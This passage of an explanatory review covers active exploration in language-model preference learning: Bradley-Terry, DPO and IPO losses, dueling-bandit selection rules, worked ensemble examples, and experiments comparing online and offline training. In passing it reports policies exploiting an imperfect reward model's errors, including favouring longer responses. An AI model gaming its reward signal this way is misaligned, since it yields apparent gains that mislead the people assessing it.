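# Does active exploration improve preference learning in language models? The experimental evidence

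## What exploration means in preference learning

Preference learning shifts a language model towards the responses people favour, by training it on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and supervised fine-tuning on example answers has taught it to follow instructions. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most makers of chatbots have used in some form.

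Preference learning can require tens or hundreds of thousands of judgements, each of which takes an annotator's time or a call to an AI judge. Usually, the model generates two responses at random and the judge picks the better one. Many of these comparisons provide little information, because the two responses are effectively the same or because earlier labels already make the preference clear. Active exploration instead uses what has been learned so far in training to choose which responses to compare. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, define it as "the tailoring of interactions to elicit useful feedback". It aims to train an equally good model with fewer labels.

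### One labelling round

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), illustrates the idea with a prompt that asks whether a comment's sentiment is positive or negative. The comment says that about 20% of our water intake comes from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers.

A labelling round begins when the training program draws such a prompt from a pool. The policy then generates several candidate responses, 16 per prompt in the work of Asghari and colleagues and 100 in that of Dwaracherla and colleagues. The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A selection rule picks two of the candidates, and the oracle, meaning whatever supplies the labels, labels the one it prefers. The program then uses the labelled pair to update the policy, a separate model that scores responses,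 or both. In practice, the program handles prompts in batches, 64 at a time in the 2026 report.

For the water comment, one possible pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Labeling that pair could teach the model something about wording but nothing about the comment. Another possible pair, which costs the same to label, is "positive" and "Neutral". For that pair, the oracle has to decide which sentiment the comment expresses.

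The oracle in these experiments is usually a model rather than a person. Asghari and colleagues use a reward model, a network trained on comparisons to score responses. Theirs is built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, was trained on human feedback, and is far larger than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model whose responses it labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses reward models of varying strength and also OpenAI's GPT-5 models as judges. A simulated oracle lets researchers repeat a whole training run with a different selection rule, which would be very expensive with human annotators, but it leaves some doubt about whether the results carry over to people.

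Oh and colleagues give pseudocode for their training loop, which samples prompts, generates candidates, forms pairs, selects some of the pairs, queries the judge and updates the policy. Only the selection step differs between the passive and active versions, so exploration is a small part of the loop.

### From a label to an update

A label is a single bit, and training needs some assumption about how that bit relates to quality. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score and ties the probability of winning to the difference between two scores:

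$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(g),\qquad g=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $\succ$ means "wins against", $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $g$ is the first response's lead in score. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so we can learn only the difference between scores from comparisons.

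To fit a reward model, the program adjusts its parameters until the observed choices become as probable as possible under this formula. A policy that simply chased the resulting scores would soon drift into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. RLHF therefore maximizes a compromise, the KL-regularized objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

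The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the pool of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from the pool and, in the first term, over responses from the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the penalty for this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

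Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective has a known exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to one. In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high scores. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The constant $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and Bradley-Terry uses only differences. It cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone, the DPO loss:

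$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one, and the average is over labelled pairs. Suppose the policy has doubled the winner's probability relative to the reference model and halved the loser's. With $\beta=0.1$, the bracket is $0.1\times(\log 2-\log\tfrac12)\approx 0.14$, so the policy, read as a reward model, gives the winner a 53% chance of being preferred. Training would keep raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

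Some pairs change the policy more than others. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the policy's implicit scores order its two responses. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin barely changes it. The choice of pair therefore matters even without a reward model.

Other methods use a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues train the language model against it by reinforcement learning, while Dwaracherla and colleagues train only the reward model.

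### Fresh responses and chosen comparisons

Training setups differ in which version of the model writes the candidate responses. In offline training, all responses are collected before training starts, usually from the reference model. Iterative training has a few large rounds, each of which collects responses from the latest policy and then trains on them. In online training, the responses come continually from the current policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, describes this range with one parameter, $s$, the number of training updates between the moments when the response-writing copy of the model receives the latest parameters. Offline training is $s=\infty$, fully online training is $s=1$, and the study also tests values of 5, 10 and 100.

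Researchers call responses on-policy when they come from the current policy or a very recent version of it. "Online" is a slightly broader term. *BPO* (2024) points out that a method is online if it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the model, but strictly on-policy only if the samples always follow the distribution of the policy being trained. An online run that keeps reusing old pairs is therefore not strictly on-policy.

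How fresh the responses are and how the program picks two of them to label are independent decisions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, treat "online interaction" and "active exploration" as separate properties and sort earlier methods by both. A program can choose pairs actively without generating fresh responses. For example, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares rules for choosing what to label while the body of the language model stays frozen and only a small reward head on top of it learns. Much online training uses fresh responses but compares random pairs.

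| | Passive sampling (random pair) | Active exploration (chosen pair) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed language model or fixed data | Offline DPO as Rafailov and colleagues outline it | Dwaracherla and colleagues; *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* |
| Responses from the policy as it trains | The random arm of Oh and colleagues; the plain online arm of Asghari and colleagues | The uncertainty-based arm of Oh and colleagues; the information-directed arm of Asghari and colleagues; the method of Liu and colleagues |

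Active exploration, as the term is used here, requires choosing a pair before the oracle labels it. Some ways of choosing pairs look like exploration but save no labels. On open-ended instructions, for example, Lanchantin and colleagues score every candidate with a reward model and run DPO on the best and the worst. The reward model is their oracle, so they have already used it on every candidate before they choose the pair.

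### A bandit with duels

The theory behind the selection rules comes from bandit problems. In the classic version, a gambler faces several slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts and must learn which is best by playing them. In a dueling bandit, the gambler picks two arms each round and learns only which one won, with some randomness in the result. A contextual dueling bandit adds a situation, the context, that changes every round and may change which arm is best. Liu and colleagues treat the prompt as the context, the possible responses as the arms, and the oracle's comparison as the duel.

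A learner in this setting can pursue two different goals. One is low regret while learning. Regret is the quality lost in each round by showing something other than the best response, and under Bradley-Terry Liu and colleagues write it as

$$R_t=r^*(x_t,y_t^*)-\frac{r^*(x_t,y_t)+r^*(x_t,y_t')}{2}$$

where $t$ numbers the round, $r^*$ is the oracle's true score, $y_t^*$ is the best response to the prompt $x_t$, and $y_t$ and $y_t'$ are the two responses on show. If the best available response scores 2 and the user sees responses scoring 2 and 1, the round costs half a point. This goal suits a chatbot that asks its own users to compare two answers, because those users have to read the answers.

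The other goal is to find the best final policy with the fewest labels, which bandit theorists call best-arm identification. This goal suits paid annotation, where showing an annotator a bad response is acceptable as long as the label is useful.

These goals can call for different comparisons. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, note that a good low-regret learner eventually compares the winner against itself. That comparison has zero regret but provides no information, so it would waste money for anyone paying per label. The language-model versions of their algorithm therefore require two distinct responses. Most experiments on language models score the finished policy, so they measure the second goal, whichever goal the selection rule was designed for.

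All of these methods work in a setting that differs from the textbook bandit, where the player can pull any arm. A language model has an astronomical number of possible responses, and most selection rules can only choose among the few it has generated.

### The selection rules

Several of the rules need an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty about a label that more data would remove. The rest is noise that remains because reasonable raters disagree. Researchers commonly estimate the epistemic part by training an ensemble of reward models on the same labels, each starting from different random parameters. The models' scores converge where the labels determine the answer, so remaining disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues used 10 small networks on top of a shared language model, and Asghari and colleagues used 100.

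Passive sampling draws two distinct responses from the policy at random. Past labels don't affect how it picks the pair, though the policy may have been trained on them.

Boltzmann exploration uses one reward model and no measure of uncertainty. It draws two candidate responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. At a high temperature all candidates are about equally likely to be drawn, and at a low one the method almost always picks the two with the highest scores.

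For every pair of candidate responses, Infomax uses each ensemble member to estimate the probability that the first beats the second, then picks the pair for which those estimates vary most. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that, because the rule selects for information regardless of response quality, it may use labels to refine the score of a response already known to be poor.

Double Thompson sampling draws one ensemble member at random and takes the response that member scores highest. It draws again for the second response, repeating until the two differ. After a set number of failures (30 in the work of Dwaracherla and colleagues), it takes a random second response. Apart from this fallback, a response enters the comparison only if it scores highest under some plausible reward model. Wu and Liu's original algorithm sampled a whole table of win probabilities between arms and used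 confidence bounds to discard arms that were unlikely to win, a step they call essential. The version for language models drops those bounds.

Liu and colleagues adapt the rule for paid annotation. They choose the first response by Thompson sampling, then pair it with the response whose probability of beating it varies most across the ensemble.

An optimism bonus works differently, because it changes the training loss and leaves the candidates alone. The principle is to act on the most favourable view of the world that the data still permit: either the view is right and the reward is high, or it is wrong and the mistake is instructive. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference model, and add to the DPO loss the term

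$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the response that the reference model wrote in round $i$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Since training minimizes the loss, the term pushes down the probability of what the reference model tends to write, and that probability has to go somewhere else. The link with optimism runs through the DPO identity above. For a given score $r(x,\tilde y)$, a smaller $\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$ implies a larger $\beta\log Z(x)$, and that quantity is the value the best policy could attain on the prompt. The policy thus behaves as though better responses existed than those the reference model offers. Xie and colleagues motivate the bonus with a proof that passive sampling can take exponentially long to find a good response to which the reference model gives little probability.

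### One prompt, four candidates

An invented example shows how much the rules differ. The policy has written responses A, B, C and D to one prompt, and three ensemble members have scored them.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.17 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | −2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The Bradley-Terry formula turns each member's scores into a probability that the first response of a pair wins. The last column gives the sample variance of the three probabilities.

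| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.065 |
| A and C | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| A and D | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.040 |
| B and C | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.071 |
| B and D | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.154 |
| C and D | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.067 |

Passive sampling, choosing evenly among the four, takes each of the six pairs with probability one in six.

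Boltzmann exploration, with the mean as its only score and a temperature of 0.1, picks A and C about 97% of the time because they have the highest means. All three ensemble members give A the same 62% chance, so the outcome is uncertain only because the oracle is noisy, and the label would provide almost no evidence about which member is more accurate.

Infomax picks B and D, the pair with the largest variance. Members 1 and 3 give B a high probability of winning and member 2 predicts that it will lose, so either label would contradict at least one member's prediction. But no member ranks D first, so if the aim is to find the best response to this prompt, one of the two responses being compared is probably not a contender.

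Double Thompson sampling always picks A and B, because members 1 and 2 rank A first, member 3 ranks B first, and the rule redraws until the two responses differ. The annotation variant of Liu and colleagues starts with A two times in three and then picks B as the opponent. One time in three it starts with B and then picks D, where the disagreement is widest.

The optimism bonus does not favor any particular pair of responses. If the policy happened to write B and the reference model wrote C, the oracle would compare them, and the bonus would then lower the probability of C whichever response won.

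We need experiments to find out which rule is best, because this example covers only one prompt. An ensemble member scores thousands of prompts with the same parameters, so a label on B and D might correct member 2 on many of them. That could be more useful than knowing the best response to this prompt.

### Counting the gain in labels

Experiments usually report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's response to that of a fixed baseline. To compare how efficiently two methods use labels, researchers can choose a target win rate and count the labels each method needs to reach it. The label-efficiency ratio is the first method's count divided by the second's. A ratio of 3 means the second method needs a third as many labels.

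A paper on active exploration may compare its method with passive online training or with offline training, and the two comparisons measure different things. An active online method differs from an offline one in two respects at once: it trains on fresh responses, and it chooses which of them to compare. At any fixed win rate the ratio splits exactly:

$$\frac{N_{\text{offline}}}{N_{\text{active}}}=\frac{N_{\text{offline}}}{N_{\text{passive online}}}\times\frac{N_{\text{passive online}}}{N_{\text{active}}}$$

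Each $N$ is the number of labels a method needs to reach that win rate. The factor $N_{\text{offline}}/N_{\text{passive online}}$ measures the gain from training online with random pairs. Only the factor $N_{\text{passive online}}/N_{\text{active}}$ measures the gain from exploration. In an invented example, offline training needs 60,000 labels, passive online training 15,000 and active online training 10,000. The total saving is sixfold, with a factor of 4 from online training and a factor of 1.5 from the selection rule. The main claim of Asghari and colleagues is a ratio relative to offline training, so it includes both factors.

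In an experiment that measures the exploration factor, the passive and active arms should have the same starting model, oracle, update and number of candidates. Otherwise, gains from other improvements will be attributed to exploration. The ratio also excludes computing time, although generating 16 responses to label two takes extra compute.

The ratio of labels that two methods need also depends on the win rate chosen as the target. Learning curves flatten, and near the top a gain of one percentage point can take a great many labels, so a modest difference in win rate becomes a very large ratio. If the slower method levels off below the target, the ratio has no finite value. The same two curves can yield a factor of 2 at one win rate and 10 at another, so a ratio means little unless the win rate is reported with it.

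## Online against offline training, with no exploration rule

In 2024, several groups studied how much fresh responses help when no rule chooses among them, mostly by comparing finished policies rather than counting labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough study that May, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained policies with the same loss on old and on fresh responses, found a clear advantage for fresh ones, and tested five explanations for it.

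### The same loss on old and fresh responses

The loss is IPO, identity preference optimization, a close relative of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO's loss always falls as the gap between winner and loser widens, while IPO's loss is lowest when the gap is exactly $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$ the target gap is 5, which means the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is about 150 times what it is under the reference model. The IPO loss doesn't depend on where the two responses came from, so it suits both offline and online training.

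Tang and colleagues used four public preference datasets. Three cover summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the fourth comes from Chat Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots. Their oracle, an 11-billion-parameter preference model trained on the original human choices, relabelled every pair. (Unlike a reward model, a preference model takes both responses as input and predicts which is preferred.) The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, the proxy, which labelled the fresh responses.

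The online learner therefore gets no extra labels from the oracle. In most reinforcement learning, an online learner has the advantage of receiving true rewards for its new actions. Here it receives only the predictions of a model trained on the old data, so it wasn't clear in advance that it would do better. The experiment holds the oracle's labels fixed and measures how much better a policy can become when training also uses fresh responses, so it doesn't estimate the label ratio directly.

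Tang and colleagues plot win rate against KL divergence from the reference model, which they treat as a budget. The baseline is a policy trained online on the oracle's own preferences, which makes it hard to beat. Every curve rises and then falls, because a policy that optimizes an imperfect proxy for quality long enough starts to exploit the proxy's errors. At a given divergence, the online policies generally won more often. Their best win rate was higher on all four datasets, with wider margins on summarization and helpfulness. Offline training was tuned more, with several learning rates, several values of $\beta$ and up to 20,000 updates, while online training used one fixed setting and 4,000 updates. Offline training also used less compute, which the comparison does not account for.

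### The shuffled-data control

One natural explanation is coverage. An online learner sees responses from thousands of successive versions of the policy, and this stream may simply be more varied than a fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues tested the idea with a design borrowed from earlier work on game-playing agents:

1. Run online training and save every batch, which consists of 32 prompts with two responses each and the proxy's labels.
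2. Give the saved batches, in their original order, to a new learner that starts from the same reference model and never generates anything. It should repeat the online run update for update, since it has the same starting parameters and the same data. It did so almost exactly, with training statistics that agreed to about 0.1%.
3. Shuffle the saved examples and train another new learner on them.

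The learner in the last step generally did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run. If coverage explained the gap, it should have done about as well as the online policy, but it came close only on Chat Arena.

Only the order of the pairs differs, so the order must matter. In the original sequence, each pair came from the policy at that point in training. After shuffling, a learner still close to the reference model may receive two responses that only a much later policy would write. Training it to prefer one of them mostly changes the probabilities of text it hardly ever produces.

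The timing doesn't have to be exact. Performance stayed the same when Tang and colleagues shuffled the data slightly, but fell when they shuffled it more.

### Quality, classification, loss and model size

Shuffling also moves weak responses from early in the run to the end of training, where they might do harm. Tang and colleagues therefore tested whether offline learners might just need better examples. They sampled both responses from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the oracle label them. An offline learner trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the reference model. This result falls short of what the theory behind offline methods predicts, which is a policy better than the one that generated the data. That prediction assumes that the data cover every possible response, but a strong policy's samples cover only a small region.

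A further test varied the source of the two responses in each pair. Pairing a response from the reference model with one from the online policy at update 800 worked much better than pairing responses from updates 800 and 4,000, although both datasets contrast a weaker model with a stronger one. It helped to have at least one response close to what the learner would generate at the start of training.

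The offline policy might also be poor at classifying which response in a pair is preferred. A policy can be used as a reward model by picking the response whose probability has risen more relative to the reference model. The proxy was more accurate than the policies, reaching 70–90% on its training data, where offline policies peaked at about 70%. But accuracy didn't predict the quality of a policy's responses. Offline policies rose from chance to 60–70% accuracy on the preference dataset, while online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better responses.

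The response probabilities help explain this odd result. In all the runs, the winning responses in the dataset became less likely during training, most steeply offline. An offline learner can classify a pair correctly by making the winner unlikely and the loser even less likely. This lowers the loss but does not determine what the policy will write instead. An online learner compares responses that it currently tends to produce, so each update directly affects what it writes.

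This behaviour might be peculiar to contrastive losses, which raise the probability of one response relative to another. To check, Tang and colleagues tried supervised training on only the winner of each pair. Online training kept its lead on two of the three datasets they report, but on Chat Arena offline training was at least as good. With this loss, however, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so coverage does seem to explain the gap when training only imitates winners.

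Finally, they tested model size by training policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. As the policies grew, the gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly. On two of three datasets, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed much faster. The shuffled-data control is therefore strong evidence about small policies with a contrastive loss, but weaker evidence about larger ones. Training on shuffled data also can't replace online training in practice, because someone has to run the online training first to get the data.

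### Who labels the fresh responses

Three months earlier, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2024) had compared online and offline training, with human raters as the final judges. At each online step, the policy, the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family, wrote two responses to a prompt. The largest PaLM 2 model chose between them, and the policy then trained on that pair. The offline arm trained on existing human preferences over responses that mostly came from other models. Besides DPO and IPO, the study included SLiC, a loss that stops widening the gap between the winning and losing responses once that gap is large enough.

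| Task and loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Summarization, IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| Summarization, SLiC | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60% | 36% | 4% |

On summarization, offline DPO began to overfit and its win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO kept improving. The online policy also wrote longer responses, which raters tend to like, but it still scored higher than the offline policy when their responses were of similar length.

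These margins are large, but besides using fresher responses, the online arm learned from a strong AI judge while the offline arm learned from human labels. When Guo and colleagues varied the judge on the summarization task, online DPO's win rate over offline DPO, as assessed by Google's Gemini Pro, fell from 82% with the largest PaLM 2 model as annotator to 47% with a mid-sized one and 36% with one the same size as the policy. Fresh responses with weak labels thus lost to old responses with human labels. Human raters saw a smaller difference with the policy-sized annotator, giving average quality scores of 3.41 for online and 3.46 for offline.

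Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving all the labels in both arms from one oracle. Their results are better evidence that freshness itself helps, while Guo and colleagues' results show how much the size of the benefit depends on the labeller. Other early comparisons had similar results. According to the summary in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), the online reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) beat DPO by only about 1% on average, but by about 10% with a "gold" reward model.

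Online training of this kind also uses many labels. Guo and colleagues found that the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 updates, or about 256,000 samples at their batch size. They considered that far too many for one user to supply.

### Where the good responses lie

Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy learning is necessary for aligning language models. A month earlier, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) made a more conditional claim in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They argued that fresh responses help most when the reference model rarely writes the best responses.

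The first experiment used a toy problem in which a response is a string of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100. In one version, the reference model seldom produced the tokens with the highest reward, and in the other it already favoured them. Using older samples slowed learning badly in the first version and only mildly in the second.

Tajwar and colleagues then trained language models to control the length of their responses, so that the true reward was easy to compute. When shorter was always better, the best responses were rare under the reference model, and PPO did better with more frequent sampling. When the target was the average length in the dataset, the freshness of the samples made little difference. On-policy DPO did best when the target was rare, ahead of offline DPO, and all the methods performed about equally when it was common. In a more realistic test, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter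 Pythia model on general instructions, and fresher samples again led to higher reward.

This may explain why Chat Arena was an exception for Tang and colleagues. They suggest that imitating the winning responses might be enough on that dataset, as we would expect if the reference model already wrote good answers. They didn't measure the overlap, so this explanation is a guess. Tang and colleagues also saw the probability of winning responses fall in all their runs, whereas Tajwar and colleagues saw it fall with the Pythia model but rise with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on data that often paired a stronger writer with a weaker one.

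A month after Tang and colleagues, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, gave a mathematical account in which coverage is the central idea. They measure how well the reference model covers another policy $\pi$ by the largest ratio between their probabilities:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that no policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that offline contrastive methods such as DPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, while local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

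For example, suppose the dataset compares only responses A and B, and A usually wins. A third response, C, never appears in it.

| | A | B | C | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Policy 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 4.3 |

Both trained policies make A twice as likely as B. The DPO loss depends only on that ratio, so it is the same for both, even though policy 2 nearly always writes C, which could be nonsense. Online training would expose the problem immediately, because policy 2 would generate C in 97% of its samples and the KL penalty on those samples would be large. Global coverage rules out the problem only if C is common enough to appear in the data, which is unrealistic for long responses because nearly all possible strings have a tiny probability.

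Tang and colleagues found that coverage doesn't explain the gap, and Song and colleagues say that it does, but they mean different things by the word. The shuffled-data control tests whether a particular collection of responses is enough. That collection is larger and more varied than the original dataset but still far from global coverage, so the fact that it fell short is compatible with the theorem. The control does rule out the more practical hope that a varied dataset would be enough. The theorem covers only reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on old data. Song and colleagues leave methods that collect new preference labels during training, such as online DPO, to future work.

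They also turned the idea into an algorithm, HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to old labelled pairs and uses fresh, unlabelled responses only to estimate the KL penalty. They report that HyPO beat DPO on general chat benchmarks and on summarization, where it had a higher win rate and stayed closer to the reference model. Fresh responses can therefore provide some of their benefit without any extra labels.

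### How often the sampling policy needs refreshing

Human labelling would be impractical if training only worked with fresh responses, since the run would have to wait for annotators after every update. Tang and colleagues' results with mild shuffling suggested that some delay is harmless. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues measured the effect of delay directly by varying $s$, the number of updates between refreshes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a more capable model than most of those in the 2024 studies, on mathematics problems and on real user prompts from WildChat.

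For mathematics, a program checked each answer against a reference solution, and each training pair had one correct and one incorrect response. For the user prompts, a reward model scored the responses. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 test and results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A dash marks a setting with no reported score.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard score, GPT-4o judge |
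|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

The advantage of online over offline training that researchers found in 2024 clearly holds in this larger model. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that learns from a whole group of responses at once, also beat offline DPO on all three tests, so the advantage doesn't depend on using DPO online. The reward model gave higher scores to long responses, and responses to user prompts grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when they chose which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for it, but some of the gain on chat may still come from exploiting the reward model.

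In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training perform similarly, but the results are less consistent across benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the model with $s=10$ kept 95% of online training's advantage over offline training. On Arena-Hard it kept only about 40%, while $s=5$ kept 95%. They found $s=100$ too unstable for user prompts with their settings. With only 1,000 prompts, 32 updates made a full pass through the data, so at $s=100$ the model would have gone through every prompt about three times between refreshes.

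Tajwar and colleagues had found that much shorter delays could slow learning. In their test with short responses as the goal, PPO learned faster when it drew new samples after one or two updates than after three or four. The number of updates is probably the wrong unit for comparing these results, because what matters is how much the current policy differs from the one that wrote the responses, and a high learning rate can change a policy more in four updates than a low one does in 100. In the toy problem, Tajwar and colleagues measured this difference and found that it grew as they sampled less often. They also found that PPO could take eight passes over each batch of samples without performing worse, probably because it ignores samples that have become too unlike the current policy's output.

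Even a delay of five or ten updates makes labelling easier to organize, because annotators or AI judges can label several batches in parallel. The 2026 Gemma experiments by Asghari and colleagues also include a periodic arm between the offline and online arms.

Refreshing the policy doesn't guarantee varied responses, however. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the entropy of the policy's next-token choices, a measure of how varied its output is, fell sharply in both online and semi-online training. It fell less on user prompts. As a policy's responses to a prompt become more alike, randomly chosen pairs of them are more likely to be near-duplicates.

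## Choosing which comparisons to label from a fixed pool

In fixed-pool experiments, all the responses exist before training starts, and each selection rule chooses pairs from the same pool. In an online experiment, by contrast, the choice of pairs changes the policy and therefore the responses it generates later. The baseline for a fixed pool is to label pairs at random. Neither arm receives fresh responses, so a gain over this baseline can't come from on-policy data.

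A fixed pool also lets researchers use real human labels. They take a dataset that people have fully labelled, hide the labels, and reveal each one only when the selection rule selects that comparison. An online experiment can't do this, because the policy generates new responses that nobody has labelled yet.

The drawback of a fixed pool is that no selection rule can choose a response outside it. Tajwar and colleagues found that newly generated responses help most when the reference model rarely writes the best ones. If the pool consists of ready-made pairs, a good rule can help only while the number of labels is well below the number of pairs, because every rule gives the same dataset once all the pairs are labelled.

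### Why uncertainty alone picks near-duplicates

An obvious rule is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which measures epistemic uncertainty as infomax does, but with entropies instead of a variance. It scores each pair by

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that ensemble member $k$ gives to $y_1$ winning, $K$ is the number of members, and $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. If every member predicts 50%, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. If half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, the score is $0.69-0.33\approx0.37$.

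Gleave and Irving tried this rule on reward models in 2022 and found no benefit over random selection. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, traced much of the problem to batches. BALD assumes that the model is retrained after every label, which is impractical with human annotators, so the program scores the whole pool once and sends the top few hundred pairs for labelling together. An ensemble that is uncertain about one pair is usually just as uncertain about similar pairs, so BALD picks all of them, even though one label might have settled most of the others. Scoring whole batches jointly would solve this, but there are too many possible batches to score, and even the approximations are slow.

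The effect was easy to see in a set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The pool has 92,858 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct posts, so each post appears six or seven times on average with different pairs of summaries. In a typical BALD batch of 320 comparisons, only about 70% of the posts were distinct. The first batch included some posts more than ten times.

### Spreading the labels over prompts

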